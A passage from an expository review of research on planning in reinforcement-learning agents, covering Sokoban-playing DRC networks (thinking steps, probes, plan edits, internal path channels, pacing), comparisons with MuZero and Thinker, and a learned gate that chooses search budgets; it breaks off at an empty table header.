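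The DRC also generalized well from small training sets. After training on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For the smaller DRC(1,1), the gap was 33.5 points. Guez and colleagues then took agents trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, performance fell by 3.5% for the DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for the DRC(1,1).

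These results suggest that the larger network learned a procedure that works on new levels, but they don't show that it plans. The ResNet solved 96% of unfamiliar levels without carrying any information from one move to the next.

An even simpler network did nearly as well, solving about 95% of ordinary levels. It was the small DRC that Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels, a DRC(1,1) whose memory they erased at every game step, so it had only a single tick to choose each move. The hard set holds 3,332 medium levels that a DRC(3,3) failed to solve after training on ordinary and medium levels until it solved around 85%.

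Memory and repeated ticks matter much more on these filtered levels. Taufeeque and colleagues retrained both networks on ordinary levels only, for twice as long:

| Training steps | ResNet, ordinary | DRC(3,3), ordinary | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
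| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

After two billion training steps, the two networks are 1.4 points apart on ordinary levels and 17.2 points apart on medium ones. The gap on medium levels was 29.3 points early in training, so longer training partly makes up for the ResNet's lack of memory, much as it replaced search in Hex.

Explicit search still helps on the hardest levels. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1) on the medium set, and it solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) solved 94% but took 10 hours.

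### Holding the agent still

Guez and colleagues gave agents trained on ordinary levels up to ten of these motionless "thinking steps" at the start of each medium level. They tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 levels, and the share solved rose by about 5%.

A plain LSTM, used as a control, also has a memory and got the same delay, but it didn't improve. So starting late doesn't help in itself, and the gain depends on what the DRC does with the time.

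Other groups have found the same result in networks they trained. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised their DRC(3,3)'s success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, though success dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. A DRC(1,1) also benefited, although it runs only one tick per game step. Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, using a symbolic description of the board instead of a picture. It also solved more medium levels when given five thinking steps, which amount to 15 extra ticks.

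Thinking time helped overall, but it also made the agent do worse on some levels. Of all the medium levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent used six thinking steps to solve 6.87% that it had failed without them, but failed 2.23% that it had previously solved. It had originally failed about 23.4%, so with the extra time it solved roughly three in ten of the levels it had failed and failed about 3% of those it had solved. It also earned a higher return on 19% of levels that it solved either way, and a lower return on 5%.

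More thinking time does not always help this network. Its memory may drift when the agent stands still for much longer than it ever did in training, but nobody has established why performance drops.

Extra training on difficult levels helps far more than extra thinking time. Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of medium levels after a billion steps of training on that set, while Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved 70.4% after a billion steps on ordinary levels. The setups differ slightly, but the gap of about 21 points is much bigger than any gain from thinking steps. Training on medium levels may have stored better shortcuts in the weights or a better way of working out each level.

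### What the extra time changes

Many of the levels that the agent solves only with extra thinking time seem to be ones where it would otherwise push a box onto a target too soon. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but failed with none. Without them, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which can block the way for other boxes. In one such level, it first pushed a box one square to the right, then blocked a third box's path to its target while pushing a second box into place. With thinking steps, it moved the second box first and left room for the others.

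This helps explain why most levels don't need the extra time. On average, the agent takes more than six steps to get its first box home anyway, and its network is running throughout. An agent that has to walk across the board before its first push gets its thinking time for free. The danger is in levels where a tempting push is available almost at once. (The DRC sometimes solves this problem for itself by walking in circles before it touches a box.)

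Levels that took the DRC(3,3) more thinking steps to solve tended to have longer optimal solutions, as expected if the network needs time to compute long routes. The DRC(1,1) showed no such trend, so extra thinking time apparently can't fully make up for a smaller network.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of positions it could explore next and always expands the one with the lowest

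steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining

A* estimated the steps remaining by summing each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. The number of positions A* expands is one measure of how much searching a level requires, but it didn't track the number of thinking steps the DRC needed.

So the DRC probably doesn't work like this version of A*. This is weaker evidence against search in general, because the number of expanded positions depends heavily on the estimate. If the estimate better accounted for which boxes block each other, different levels would be hard for the search.

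Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the DRC's final block with one that works on boards of any size, then tested the agent on larger puzzles designed by people. On most collections, two to four thinking steps improved performance, and more steps brought no further gain. One puzzle needed 128 steps, or 384 ticks. The agent solved another with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. These last two results could be flukes, since each comes from a single puzzle.

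Erasing the agent's memory is a better test of how it solves levels it can manage without extra time. In later work on the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 of its 96 memory channels as holding planned moves. They wiped what these channels carried over from the previous game step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen planning channels reduced it by 41.3%.

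If the network had to start afresh at every move, it would lose far more than the few points that extra time adds, because it depends on work it did several moves earlier. This doesn't mean that the task itself requires memory, since the ResNet solves 59.4% of medium levels without any.

### Did the choice of levels create the gain?

The medium levels are an unusual sample. A DRC with one tick and no memory kept failing them, so they are exactly the levels where more ticks and more memory should help.

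Selection alone can't have produced the gain, because each agent faced the same levels with and without thinking steps, and the agent used to filter the levels was not among those tested. But selection can make the effect look much bigger than it would be on ordinary levels.

Testing on filtered levels makes the benefit of extra thinking time look larger than it is across ordinary levels. The filtering agent solved about 95% of ordinary levels, so at most about 5% of newly generated levels could have entered the medium set. A gain of 4.7 points on those levels adds at most about 0.24 points across all levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent already solved 99.3% of ordinary levels, so extra thinking could have added at most 0.7 points there. The filtered levels are useful for detecting that the DRC computes something over time, but they give a poor estimate of how often its success depends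 on having more time.

### Could simple rules produce the same gain?

A different worry is that the DRC may be repeating a simple rule of thumb and never comparing plans at all. A small example shows how far such a rule could go. Suppose every square of a maze stores a guess d of its distance from the exit. The exit stores 0, all other squares start with a very large number, and every square keeps updating its guess from its neighbours:

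d(square) ← 1 + the smallest d among its neighbours

After k passes, the estimated distance to the exit is correct for every square within k steps of it. An agent that starts 12 steps away and follows decreasing distances therefore needs 12 passes. At nine passes per game step, it would not have enough to find the route if it had to move after the first step, but it would if it waited for one more.

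Extra time helps this rule, helps it more on longer routes, and stops helping once the numbers have settled, even though the rule never compares two complete routes. The main thinking-step results therefore don't show whether the network is searching or repeating a local rule. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly consider their evidence compatible with both search and heuristics that gradually refine a single plan.

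This matters less than it seems for whether the agent uses its cache, though. The agent stores the maze rule but has to work out the distances each time, because they depend on where the walls are in that maze. If the DRC does something similar, it computes its routes each time even if it never searches in the strict sense, and many people would call that planning.

### Comparison with MuZero

The DRC learns Sokoban much faster than MuZero does. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, compared both with an agent of their own, which learns a model of the game and also learns how to use it, deciding for itself which futures to imagine before each move:

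| Agent | Solved after 20 million frames | Solved after 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, original results | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, retrained | 68% | 92% |
| MuZero | 0% | 21% |

MuZero can play Sokoban well. The MuZero figures come from Hamrick and colleagues, whose agents solved 97% of levels once fully trained. The DRC's advantage is therefore mostly that it learns faster. Its design also suits the game, because it keeps a separate memory for each square of the board and every move has local effects.

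Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) later tested a stronger version of MuZero in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They gave it 100 simulations per move and Thinker's model, which also learns to predict what the board will look like. It did better than the MuZero in the table, but Thinker again did best. Bush and colleagues cite this comparison to support their claim that DRC agents outperform MuZero in Sokoban. All the agents trained for only 25 million steps, so this comparison also provides little evidence of how they would compare after long training. Training took about seven days for MuZero and two for the DRC on the same type of chip.

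The 2024 experiment was mainly meant to predict each agent's next five moves. A predictor given only the current position and move got all five of MuZero's moves right 40% of the time. This rose to 87% when the predictor was also given the imagined future that MuZero's search had visited most. The DRC's internal state helped only moderately, and so did the activations of IMPALA, an agent without memory that Chung and colleagues class as non-planning. The DRC's state might have helped because it contained a plan, or merely because it described the board in a more convenient form. Chung and colleagues point out that telling these apart would require interpreting the network's internals.

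## The plan inside the Sokoban network and how it is built

A DRC solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before acting, but its behaviour alone can't show whether it uses that time to build a plan. Two overlapping groups of researchers have examined the internals of trained DRCs. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC, used probes to read plans from its memory, and rewrote those plans. Taufeeque and colleagues did much the same with their own DRC in 2024, and in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* they traced the plan to the network's weights.

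### Reading the plan

Since a DRC keeps separate memory for each square, Bush and colleagues guessed that it might store its plan square by square too. They trained some probes to predict which way the agent will next push a box off a square, and others to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the steps of an episode only after it had finished.

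The probes are deliberately simple. One layer's memory holds 32 numbers g for each square, and the probe has a learned vector wₖ for each answer k. It calculates

lₖ = wₖ · g

and picks the answer with the highest l. With only 160 weights, a probe can't solve Sokoban by itself. It could still pick up simple regularities (a box already on a target rarely moves, for instance), so Bush and colleagues also trained a control probe that saw the contents of the square instead of the network's memory.

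Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore scored each answer separately:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "up" squares it finds. Averaged over the five answers, the box probe scored 0.93 on the network's middle layer, against 0.25 for the control. The probe for the agent's own steps scored 0.86, against 0.23 for the control.

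The network stores information about each square at that square's position. Giving the box probe the eight surrounding squares as well doubled the control's score to 0.52, but raised the score from the network's memory only from 0.93 to 0.95.

The plan seems to be a map of arrows rather than a numbered list of moves. Bush and colleagues tested for a numbered list by training probes to predict what the agent would do in exactly one step, two steps, and so on up to ten. These probes took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights, yet they did only moderately better than their control. The map still contains sequences of future moves, because the arrows can be followed from a box to a target, but it doesn't show which box goes first.

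Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the hard levels. Their box probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, which is more steps than most ordinary levels take to solve (the median is 30). They excluded the first five steps of each level from this figure because the plan was still forming.

### Watching the plan form

To see the earlier stages, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels and decoded the plan after each of the 15 ticks. In all three layers, the decoded plan steadily got better at predicting what the agent went on to do. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same improvement in their network, where the planned box routes also grew longer. If the network were recalling a complete solution from its weights, the first plan should have been about as good as the last.

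In one level, the first decoded plan sends a box down a corridor by the shortest route, which would cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the plan initially sends two boxes to the same target, then sends one elsewhere. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. Bush and colleagues made these levels by hand to show such changes clearly, so the examples don't show how often the changes happen.

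For a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, with one box at the mouth of the corridor and another at the far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three thinking steps to solve at least half. In the decoded plans, a route grew backward from the far box, and the plan for the near box changed once that route reached the mouth of the corridor, which may explain why the agent needed more steps for the longer corridor.

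### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent could walk either route to the area containing the boxes, and in the other it could push a box along either route to a target. They designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to make 200.

The agent normally takes the short route. To change this, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route at every step. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route:

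| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between sets. Some probably disturbed the short route enough to make the agent avoid it. The box edits in layer 3 are the clearest evidence because random vectors almost never had the same effect there.

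Edits can also make the agent play better. Bush and colleagues made another 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. They wrote in either an arrow directing the agent into the corridor or one directing the near box out of the way. At suitable strengths, both edits let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, much as extra thinking time does.

The two edits worked best in different layers. In layer 2, the arrow into the corridor was very effective, while the box arrow did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow was much more effective than the corridor arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its routes in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. By layer 3, it may be too late for a route into the corridor to change what happens to the box.

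### Why the other edits worked less often

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change individual moves on the hard levels. If h is the network's activation at a square and p is the probe's vector for the desired direction, their edit was

h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) · p / ‖p‖²

The intervention makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the intended direction to at least α. It also sets the probe's scores for the other directions to zero. The box then moved as intended 49.3% of the time.

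This is well below Bush and colleagues' best result of 80.6%, but the two experiments measured different things. In the handmade levels, both routes lead to a solution. On a hard level, a randomly chosen push will often make it unsolvable, and the agent seemed to resist edits that would trap a box against a wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also calculated a best-case score. They tried all three alternative directions for each move and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. This raised the figure to 82.5%. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of working, would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so the higher score doesn't show that trapped boxes caused most of the failures.

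The size of the edit also matters. Bush and colleagues repeatedly crossed out the whole short route, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the box or agent currently stood, so the rest of the plan still followed the old route. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better route and followed that instead. The network can easily undo an edit to one square because it keeps recomputing the plan.

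The results for the agent's own route differ even more, at 98.8% in the handmade levels and 7.1% on the hard ones (20.7% in the best case). In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent can choose freely where to walk. On ordinary levels, it spends much of its time pushing boxes, and then the box's route determines where it has to step. Taufeeque and colleagues later used this to explain why their edits to the agent's route had less effect than those to box routes.

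### The channels that hold the plan

Probes show that the network has a plan but not how it computes that plan, so Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in their DRC's memory. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square.

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| A box will leave this square in a particular direction | 20 |
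| The agent will leave this square in a particular direction | 10 |
| Planned moves in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| The positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unclear | 21 |

The first three rows make up the 59 path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues wiped in their memory test, cutting the solve rate by more than half. Researchers can read the plan directly from these channels, without training a probe. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action in the intended way 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than edits based on the probe did in the best case. Editing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the probes had also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan, so edits based on the probes changed some things that didn't matter.

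Some path channels store moves for roughly the next 10 steps, and others store moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will leave a square to the right and the second will later leave it downwards, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel, so the later move stays in a long-term channel. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the later move passes into the short-term "down" channel.

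To turn box routes into actions, the network copies them into the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. The agent channels also compute the agent's path to the box. Another set of channels picks out the move planned for the agent's current square and spreads it across the whole board, where the final block reads it.

### How a route grows

The network starts a route from the picture of the level. Its first filters activate a few path-channel squares next to each box, pointing away from it, and a few next to each target, pointing towards it.

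The network then extends these fragments with kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how much each square's value depends on the squares around it. Let R(x, y) be the activation for "a box will leave this square to the right" and D(x, y) the activation for "down", with y increasing down the board. In an idealised form, one update is

R(x, y) ← a·R(x−1, y) + b·R(x+1, y) + t·D(x, y−1) + e(x, y)

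- The a term extends a route forward. If a box will move right from the square on the left, it will arrive here and can keep going.
- The b term extends a route backward. If the plan needs a box to move right from the next square, one way to get it there is to push it right from this one.
- The t term adds a turn, since a box moving down from the square above will arrive here and may then go right.
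- The e term is evidence from the level itself. It is positive near boxes and targets, and negative where the route should stop, such as at a wall.

The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

These kernels encode some of Sokoban's rules. They place activation on the square a box would reach after a push, and the negative evidence prevents moves into walls. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a learned transition model, a model of how each action changes the state, although training never required the network to learn one.

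The network trained on small boards, and this account also explains why its planned routes faded after 10 to 15 squares on much larger ones. If the kernels extend routes, strengthening them should help. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2 without further training, and the network could then solve zigzag levels as large as 25×25 squares, up from 15×15. Larger multipliers were less reliable and could leave a route stuck in a loop.

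### Choosing between two equal routes

When a box can reach a target by more than one route, the network needs to choose one. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a level where the target is below and to the right of a box. The box can go down then right, or right then down, and both routes are equally long.

By the second tick of the first game step, the beginnings of both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" have similar activations on the box's square. Both routes then grow from the box and from the target. By the last tick of the second game step, "down" has a higher activation than "right" on the box's square. The remaining activation along the other route soon disappears.

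The choice comes from competition between short-term channels. Each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others on the same square, so a small lead grows quickly. For example, suppose "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.48, and that each update multiplies a direction's value by 1.2 and subtracts 0.4 times its rival's value:

| Updates | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
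| 3 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

These numbers are illustrative, but the real network behaves similarly. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active.

In the real network, "down" wins because it strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does. This bias is harmless here because the routes are equally good, but it means the weights can favour a direction for reasons unrelated to the level.

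### Backing out of a dead end

The kernels that extend a route can also remove it. In a 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched a route grow backward from a target to a junction, where it could continue straight or turn. The straight kernels are stronger, so the route continued straight, then turned at one wall and ran into another.

The second wall produced negative activation. The kernels passed this back along the route, just as they had passed positive activation forward, which weakened the branch all the way to the junction. The other branch then won the competition there and eventually joined the route growing from the box.

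To test this explanation, the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive. The network no longer backed out, and its plan went straight through the wall.

They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a route next to a negative square lost more than half its activation in one step. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. A lower figure is expected for short-term channels because their negative values also come from the competition between directions.

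The same mechanism appeared when Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most had a clear pattern of competition. In the original network, that pattern emerged after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

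### Is this search?

The researchers disagree about whether the DRC searches, since search requires comparing rival plans by their value as well as forming them.

Bush and colleagues think the network's planning method strongly resembles a parallel bidirectional search. It is bidirectional in that it builds a route from both ends, which can be efficient because the two halves only have to meet in the middle. It is parallel because the network updates every square at once, whereas a conventional search usually extends one position at a time.

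They also found that this process works in levels unlike those in training. The network connected boxes to targets when there were five or six of each, and even when the agent was missing from the board. When a wall appeared across a planned route partway through a level, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples they show.

The network was less reliable when a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route. It switched to the new route in three examples and kept the old one in the other two. Bush and colleagues suspect that it treats some routes as finished and stops looking for alternatives. A planner that searched from scratch at every step would have found the shortcut.

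Taufeeque and colleagues were more sceptical in 2024, after they looked for such a comparison and failed to find one. A probe given a whole layer could predict the network's value estimate almost perfectly, but probes on individual squares did much worse and showed no visible pattern of separate values for separate plans. A probe given only the average activation across the board did nearly as well as the whole-layer probe. The network may therefore estimate value largely by counting the squares in its current plan.

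Their later work overturned part of this negative result. In 2024 they hadn't found several plans present at once or any mechanism for choosing between them, but both appear in the example with two equal routes.

Evaluation is still in dispute. Taufeeque and colleagues now think that path-channel activations work somewhat like a value function. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation, both spread along the routes, and the network selects the direction with the most activation. They even call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation.

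But these activations don't reflect the reward's penalty of 0.1 per step, which should give a longer route a lower value. The network usually chooses the shorter route anyway, because routes grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first.

To test whether the network chooses a route by its length or by how soon the plan for it is complete, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, but each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer route, which had stronger activation when it reached the target. At one step per square, the longer route earns 0.6 less reward. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

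The DRC generates alternative routes, rejects ones that hit obstacles, and selects one. It seems to check whether a route works without calculating how much reward it will bring. The network does more than the simple maze rule in which distances spread from square to square, because it also has competing routes and a way to abandon them, but it does less than a search that compares expected returns. It could choose badly if two workable routes differed greatly in reward and that difference didn't affect how quickly they connected.

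The mechanism also explains how the network routes a single box much better than how it coordinates four. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another, or why a small and apparently irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan. Their 2024 paper includes a level in which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. Search would be most useful for choosing the order of the pushes, which is often what makes Sokoban hard, but the evidence for search is weakest there.

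### Other networks and another game

A network doesn't need memory or repeated ticks to form a plan. Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet, which chooses each move in a single pass. The probes got better at reading box routes up to about the tenth block and the agent's route up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the ResNet first works out where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move. Edits to its plan in the first block were very successful, although the researchers had to make the vectors four times stronger.

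Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan in their own ResNet. A probe that read all its layers predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. Unlike the DRC's plan, the ResNet's didn't improve as the level went on, because the ResNet has to rebuild it from scratch at every move.

Like Leela's chess network, the Sokoban network seems to do some new calculation in a single pass, constructing a route for the particular level. Similar computation could explain some of the skill that MuZero's policy network showed in Sokoban without search.

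Bush and colleagues also found editable plans in two other versions of the DRC, one with one layer and nine ticks per step, and the other with nine layers and one tick per step. The nine-layer network stored box routes reliably only in layers 6 to 8. Editing the routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8.

The evidence for planning is weaker outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report preliminary probing results that suggest planning in a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, but probing alone can't show that the agent acts on the plan. Mini PacMan also takes place on a grid where most effects are local, which suits the DRC's design. The researchers leave open whether a more generic network would learn to plan in a less convenient environment.

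## How agents learn when to plan

Planning takes time, and time usually has a price. Suppose an agent would take action a₀ now and action a₁ after planning further. It should plan further when

E[Q(s, a₁)] − Q(s, a₀) > cost of the time

The Q values here are true expected returns, not the agent's estimates. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for computing. If more planning wouldn't change the action, the left side is zero, even if the situation looks hard.

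Sokoban shows how the sums work out. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC with a penalty of 0.1 per step, a reward of 10 for finishing and γ = 0.97. Ignoring the smaller rewards for single boxes, an agent that finishes on step T earns

V(T) = 10γᵀ⁻¹ − 0.1 · (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

This comes to 2.14 for a level that takes 30 steps and 1.81 for one that takes 32. An agent that ruins the level and wanders until the 120-step limit earns −3.25.

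Now suppose the agent can spend two steps walking away and back before its first push, which gives its network more time to compute. If p is its chance of finishing without the detour and q its chance with it, the detour pays when

q · (1.81 + 3.25) > p · (2.14 + 3.25)

A two-step detour to think raises an agent's return only if it increases the chance of finishing the level by about 6% in relative terms, for example from 80% to about 85%. If the chance is already above 94%, no two-step detour can raise the return. The DRC solves 99% of ordinary levels, so always taking the detour would lower its return there, and it would gain only if it could identify the risky levels.

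### Walking in circles

The DRC sometimes delays by walking in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels. Most began in the first five steps, before the agent had made many irreversible pushes.

They then compared the decoded box plans of agents that were circling with those of agents at the same point in other episodes. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% otherwise. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, against 0.60 elsewhere. The agent therefore tends to circle when its plan is poor. But a poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster improvement is weak evidence that the agent circles in order to think.

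Better evidence comes from giving the agent time to think without walking in cycles. Forcing it to take six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also stopped the agent just before it walked a cycle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps.

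These results could also arise if the agent sometimes moves before its plan has settled and then backtracks. It seems to have done this in one handmade level with two equally good paths, where it took three steps to the right, turned back and went left. Such backtracking also counts as a cycle, and thinking steps would remove it too, because the plan would settle before the agent moved.

A retraining experiment helps separate the two explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could also stand still. They set the penalty for standing still between 0.05 and 0.1 and kept the penalty for moving at 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the agents did it, while the total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. If the cycles had all been false starts, the agents would have had little reason to replace them with standing still,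 so training evidently rewards the delay itself.

Taufeeque and colleagues think that a small fraction of cycles are accidental. During some cycles, the plan did not improve unusually, and some cycles remained even when the agent could stand still with little penalty. The agent also cycles after it has made a level unsolvable, when more thinking cannot help.

The researchers call most of the pacing deliberate, but the network may have no explicit representation of waiting. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored an F1 of only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes. Ordinary reinforcement learning could produce the pacing without such a representation. If the agent delays its first push and the level then goes better than the critic predicted, training makes the delay more likely.

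### How the benefit changes during training

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how much extra thinking time helped at different stages of training, by subtracting the success rate with no thinking steps from the rate with eight. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

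They speculate that the network gets better at timing its thinking on medium levels, so it benefits less from forced pauses. This is plausible because pacing already gives the agent extra time to think, which leaves less for forced pauses to add.

A simpler explanation is that the agent has fewer failures left to fix. Between 100 million and two billion training steps, its failure rate on medium levels fell from 52% to 23%. Even if extra time always let the agent solve the same share of the levels it would otherwise fail, the benefit of that time would have more than halved. Better cached knowledge could have lowered the failure rate without the agent learning when to think. Measuring how often the agent paces at each stage of training, and on which levels, would help decide between these explanations.

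### A search budget that the agent chooses

MuZero can't vary how much it plans from move to move. Its designers set the number of simulations, so it runs as many for an obvious move as for one that decides the game. According to *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025), the original AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training and used a twentieth of its remaining time per move in matches. The match rule adjusts planning to the time left, but not to the position.

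Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a gate, to set the budget for an AlphaZero-style planner. They first trained the planner and froze it. The gate then learned from each game's own rewards in three real-time arcade games and in versions of Hex and Go played with a clock.

In the arcade games, each decision works as follows:

1. The gate looks at the screen, the planner's internal features and the planner's value estimate, and picks a search lasting k frames, from 1 to 4.
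2. The search runs 32 simulations per frame. Meanwhile, the planner's policy network plays the first k − 1 frames on its own, which takes it about two milliseconds per move.
3. The search takes those moves into account, so it plans for the situation the agent will be in when the search ends.
4. On frame k, the agent plays the move that the search chose, and the gate decides again.

This setup doesn't need a hand-set penalty for planning. The penalty for a longer search is exactly the reward the agent loses by playing from its cached policy while the environment keeps running. The average number of simulations per frame is also the same for every k, so the gate can't improve results simply by using more computation.

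In Hex and Go, the board waits but the clock runs down, and an agent that runs out of time has to play the rest of the game from its policy alone. The gate beat the best fixed budget in all five games:

| Game | Best fixed budget | Score with that budget | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 96 simulations | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 96 simulations | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 32 simulations | 14.91 | 16.54 |
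| Speed Hex | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The Hex and Go scores are averages over matches against the other strategies, where 0.5 is an even result. In these two games, the gate also beat handwritten rules, such as spending most of the time in the middle of the game. The arcade games had no such baseline. In Tetris, where the gain was largest, a simple rule that searches longer when the board is full might have achieved much of the same improvement.

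The gate never turns search off, since its smallest option is 32 simulations in the arcade games, 16 in Go and 2 in Hex. In Tetris, it picks the smallest option almost only on nearly empty boards, where any sensible placement will do. On boards that are about a quarter full or more, it searches for two or four frames. In Snake, it similarly mostly reacts quickly on open boards and searches longer when the snake has few safe ways to go.

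In Pac-Man, by contrast, the agent searches least when a ghost is close. A better move might help a lot at these dangerous moments, but one that arrives three frames late may be useless. Muppidi and colleagues say the gate plans deeply when the state is dangerous or constrained, which fits Tetris and Snake but not their own Pac-Man result. The cost-benefit rule fits all three games, because danger can raise both the value of a better move and the harm of waiting for it.

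In Hex and Go, the gate also adjusts its search to the time available. With little time it mostly picks the shortest search, and with plenty it uses longer ones much more often. Muppidi and colleagues call this generalisation across clock settings, but the gate had already trained with all five settings used in the Go test.

They also removed the gate's inputs one at a time. Removing the planner's value estimate made little difference in any of the arcade games, while removing the planner's internal features cut the Tetris score from 44.0 to 33.2. The gate therefore didn't rely mainly on the single value estimate, but this doesn't show that stored values are irrelevant to its choice, because the internal features may well carry the same information.

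The gate kept working when the game and the planner ran on separate chips in real time. On the fastest hardware, scores stayed close to those in simulation. On slower chips at high frame rates, the search often missed its deadline, up to half the time in Tetris.

### Learning what to imagine

The gate controls how long the agent searches, but the search follows AlphaZero's fixed formula. Thinker, which outperformed the DRC early in Sokoban training, instead learns how to search within a fixed number of steps. Chung and colleagues gave it 19 imaginary steps before each real one. On each imaginary step, the agent picks an action to try in its learned model and decides whether to return to the present and start another line of play. It receives rewards only from the real game, so it learns to imagine whatever helps it act well there.

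Thinker tends to follow one line of imagined moves until it goes wrong, for instance when a push gets a box stuck, whereas MCTS returns to the root each time it adds a node. Agents did just as well in Sokoban with ten steps per move as with 20.

Thinker also has a cached base policy, which learns to copy the agent's real moves. Comparing the two gives another version of the test in which researchers switch search off. Across 57 Atari games, the full agent had a median score of 261% of human performance and the base policy 160%. The difference varied enormously:

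| Game | Base policy alone | With imagination |
|---|---|---|
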